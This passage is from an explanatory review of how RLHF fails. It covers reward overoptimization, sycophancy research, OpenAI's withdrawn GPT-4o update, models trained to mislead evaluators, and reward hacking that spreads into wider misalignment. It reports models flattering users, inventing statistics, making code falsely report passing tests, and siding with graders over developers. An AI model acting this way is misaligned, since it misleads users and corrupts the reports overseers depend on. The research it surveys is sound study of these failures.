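α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors cancel that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

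With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7, and by about 55 the policy is no better than when it started. If β is 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of about 20. Larger reward models lowered β while α stayed nearly constant, so developers could train for longer and get better answers. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

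A larger policy did not help in the same way. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and Hou and colleagues later found the same pattern in much larger models. But the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between predicted and actual reward was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no evidence that better pretraining protects a policy from a faulty reward model. A base model isn't trained against a reward model, so this fault comes entirely from the feedback stage.

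The KL penalty, the usual protection, also helped less than expected. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without it, so adding the penalty was only equivalent to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They expected collecting new comparisons as the policy changes to help more. If α and β stay the same from round to round, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final score. They did not test this prediction.

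Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) combined the amounts of data and optimisation in one formula, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The improvement is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no improvement, and adding comparisons helps only very slowly. If the formula is taken literally, doubling the best improvement possible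 with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion comparisons.

All of these experiments treat the judge as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves out labellers' own errors, such as choosing an answer that only appears to match what they want. A reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would reproduce those errors.

### Telling users what they want to hear

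Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief or praising weak work. InstructGPT's acceptance of false premises was a mild case. People like being agreed with, so models may learn sycophancy from human comparisons.

The earliest measurements did not support the claim that training for approval makes models more sycophantic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked a multiple-choice question on the subject. Larger models agreed with the user more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large pretrained models in the 2022 study already agreed with users, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency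 nor removed it.

The result did not hold for OpenAI's base models. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on them and reported the results in *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Only some of the later instruction-following models clearly agreed with users.

Yao and colleagues explain part of the conflict by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished ones, on multiple-choice questions. When a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, every base model shifted towards B. A professor's opinion moved base models more than that of a stranger who was usually wrong, and later training rarely changed which source had more influence. Tests on base models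 with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar results, so deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and persists in larger models.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept their answer. Every model with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally confident. On the questions they had been most confident about, the models with further training still abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

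Preference data is not clearly the cause of this tendency to give in. In the Tülu 3 family, the model trained only on demonstrations gave in most, and DPO reduced the tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency increased at every stage of training, including DPO. The data and instructions seem to matter more than the kind of training.

Further training can even make models more resistant to a false claim in the prompt. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger base models were more confident in correct answers but also slightly more responsive to pressure, so the share of answers they changed hardly fell with size. Instruction-tuned models changed fewer answers as they grew. In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the instruction-tuned model resisted its most damaging kind of pressure better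 than its base model did, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The instruction-tuned models had been through their developers' full post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference data, but it does show that making a base model larger isn't enough by itself.

#### What people's choices reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether human preference comparisons cause sycophancy. They first found it in all five assistants they tested, which included commercial and open models. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answer.

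"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

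A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded both how far each reply agreed and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about moral or personal matters, and gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

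| Source of comparisons | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena's public votes | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In most pairs from the last two sources, the two replies agreed with the user equally. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This weakens the general claim that human feedback teaches flattery, but the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large. A developer who trained on those votes would reward a model for endorsing bad moral judgements.

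Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. The differences between the datasets make this plausible, but the study measured the bias in existing comparisons, not the effect of rebalancing them. Checking that raters agree, a common form of quality control, may not catch bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias and therefore agree on wrong judgments.

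The problem also occurs with AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading rules based on values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a model judge favour agreement. A small Llama model trained on rules that emphasised these values had a rate of inappropriate agreement about 3 points higher than one trained on rules that played them down.

#### How training amplifies a small bias

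A slight bias in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to work out when this happens. The formula weights each answer by exp(r/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers that agree than among answers that correct the user. This is almost the same as comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine which average is higher.

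Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. The reward model scores every correction 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and score −1, and 10% are persuasive and score 1. Agreement therefore scores lower than correction on average, and light training, at β = 1, reduces it to 13%. Stronger training, at β = 0.2, raises it to 79%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are then persuasive. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the lightly trained policy, would wrongly expect the stronger training to reduce agreement too.

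This effect also depends on pretraining. If the starting model gives the facts such high probability that it almost never agrees with the mistake, training has little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. The correction does not aim to remove sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a way to recognise that the user is wrong, which is often difficult.

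#### Correcting the reward model

Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately severe, since the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

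As a correction, the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They then used the reward model to select the best of many answers from a model told to be sycophantic. The ordinary reward model already reduced sycophancy, and the added exchange reduced it somewhat further, but there was still a lot of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the ordinary reward model's selections were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

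During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways: its feedback on users' work became more biased, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But the model was already sycophantic when that training began, so Sharma and colleagues thought that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. The reward model's main failure was not removing this existing sycophancy.

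Another remedy uses no new preference data. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on computer-generated examples mixed with ordinary instruction data. Before this, the models agreed with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums, which the models could otherwise identify as wrong. Afterwards, the larger models were almost always right whatever the user said, even though the added examples contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did not show this improvement. Where a developer knows exactly which behaviour to correct, suitable examples can apparently replace human comparisons.

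#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, within four days of starting the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

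OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, feedback both contributed to the problem and had previously helped prevent it. Users usually rate advice before finding out whether it was any good, a weakness that ratings of single answers share with comparisons.

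OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A higher win rate would not have been reassuring, because it would also have measured approval.

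The earlier version had also been through OpenAI's post-training, so the episode does not compare a post-trained model with a base model. OpenAI's immediate remedy was to return to that version. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when users' ratings were good. OpenAI published this account on 2 May, too soon to know whether the new checks worked.

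### Wrong answers that persuade

Sycophancy exploits what judges like, but a policy can also exploit what they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks where they knew the right answers but the evaluators did not.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned from demonstrations. For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They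 had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, a check similar to how their evaluators checked code.

| | Passages, judgements of arguments | Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
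| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that sounded relevant, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

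As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people far less. The fault therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment did not include a larger base model, so it can't show whether scaling would produce equally persuasive errors. Scaling might do so to some extent, because evaluators already accepted 30% to 47% of the models' wrong answers before RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues found that larger base models replace some obviously useless answers with wrong ones. But the increase after RLHF came from training on approval, since the models' size did not change.

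These evaluators were experienced readers and programmers. They earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so finding more careful raters may not fix the problem. More time might have helped, since three minutes is very little for a long passage, but a developer who collects millions of judgements would face the same pressure to hurry.

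Another proposal is to give raters AI assistance, such as a model that criticises the answer, writes test cases, breaks the task into parts or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues recommend research on such assistance but did not try it, and they note that most studies had not tested it on errors that mislead people. They tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

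### Faults that the training prompts do not bring out

Even a perfect judge can correct only the behaviour that appears during training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models trained at Anthropic that learned to get high rewards in real coding environments without doing the task, for instance by making a program report that it had passed its tests. After learning this reward hacking, the models began to misbehave in other ways. RLHF on chat-like prompts corrected their behaviour in chat but left them misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out work. Tests limited to chat would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

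The misbehaviour came from learning to cheat, not from RLHF, though RLHF fixed less of it than it seemed to. A larger base model that had never trained in those environments would have lacked this cause of misbehaviour.

In the same study, widening the range of prompts in the safety training worked as a remedy. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that doing so no longer counts as disobedience. A follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute gave less clear results. In that study, a prompt asking the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, but rates were low on all but one test and the margins of error were wide.

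Widening the range of prompts may also not always be enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its developers intended. If it predicts the grader correctly, it earns the same reward as a well-intentioned model on every training prompt. Adding prompts can't distinguish the two unless the grader's judgement is better than the model predicts.

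Højmark and colleagues tested whether a trained model follows its developers or its grader by changing what it believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents describing the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise. The first copy should break the promise less often than the second if the model follows its developers, and more often if it follows the grader.

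They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

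This finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, not just human preferences. The run aimed to improve o3's abilities, and the grader in the documents scored code automatically. Højmark and colleagues think a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to approval in conversation, but they did not test one, nor did they test a base model. The versions of o3 differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in size, so scaling pretraining does not explain the trend.

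There is still little evidence about how to remedy this fault. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its released models. It tentatively credited newer environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training. But its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for those behaviours.
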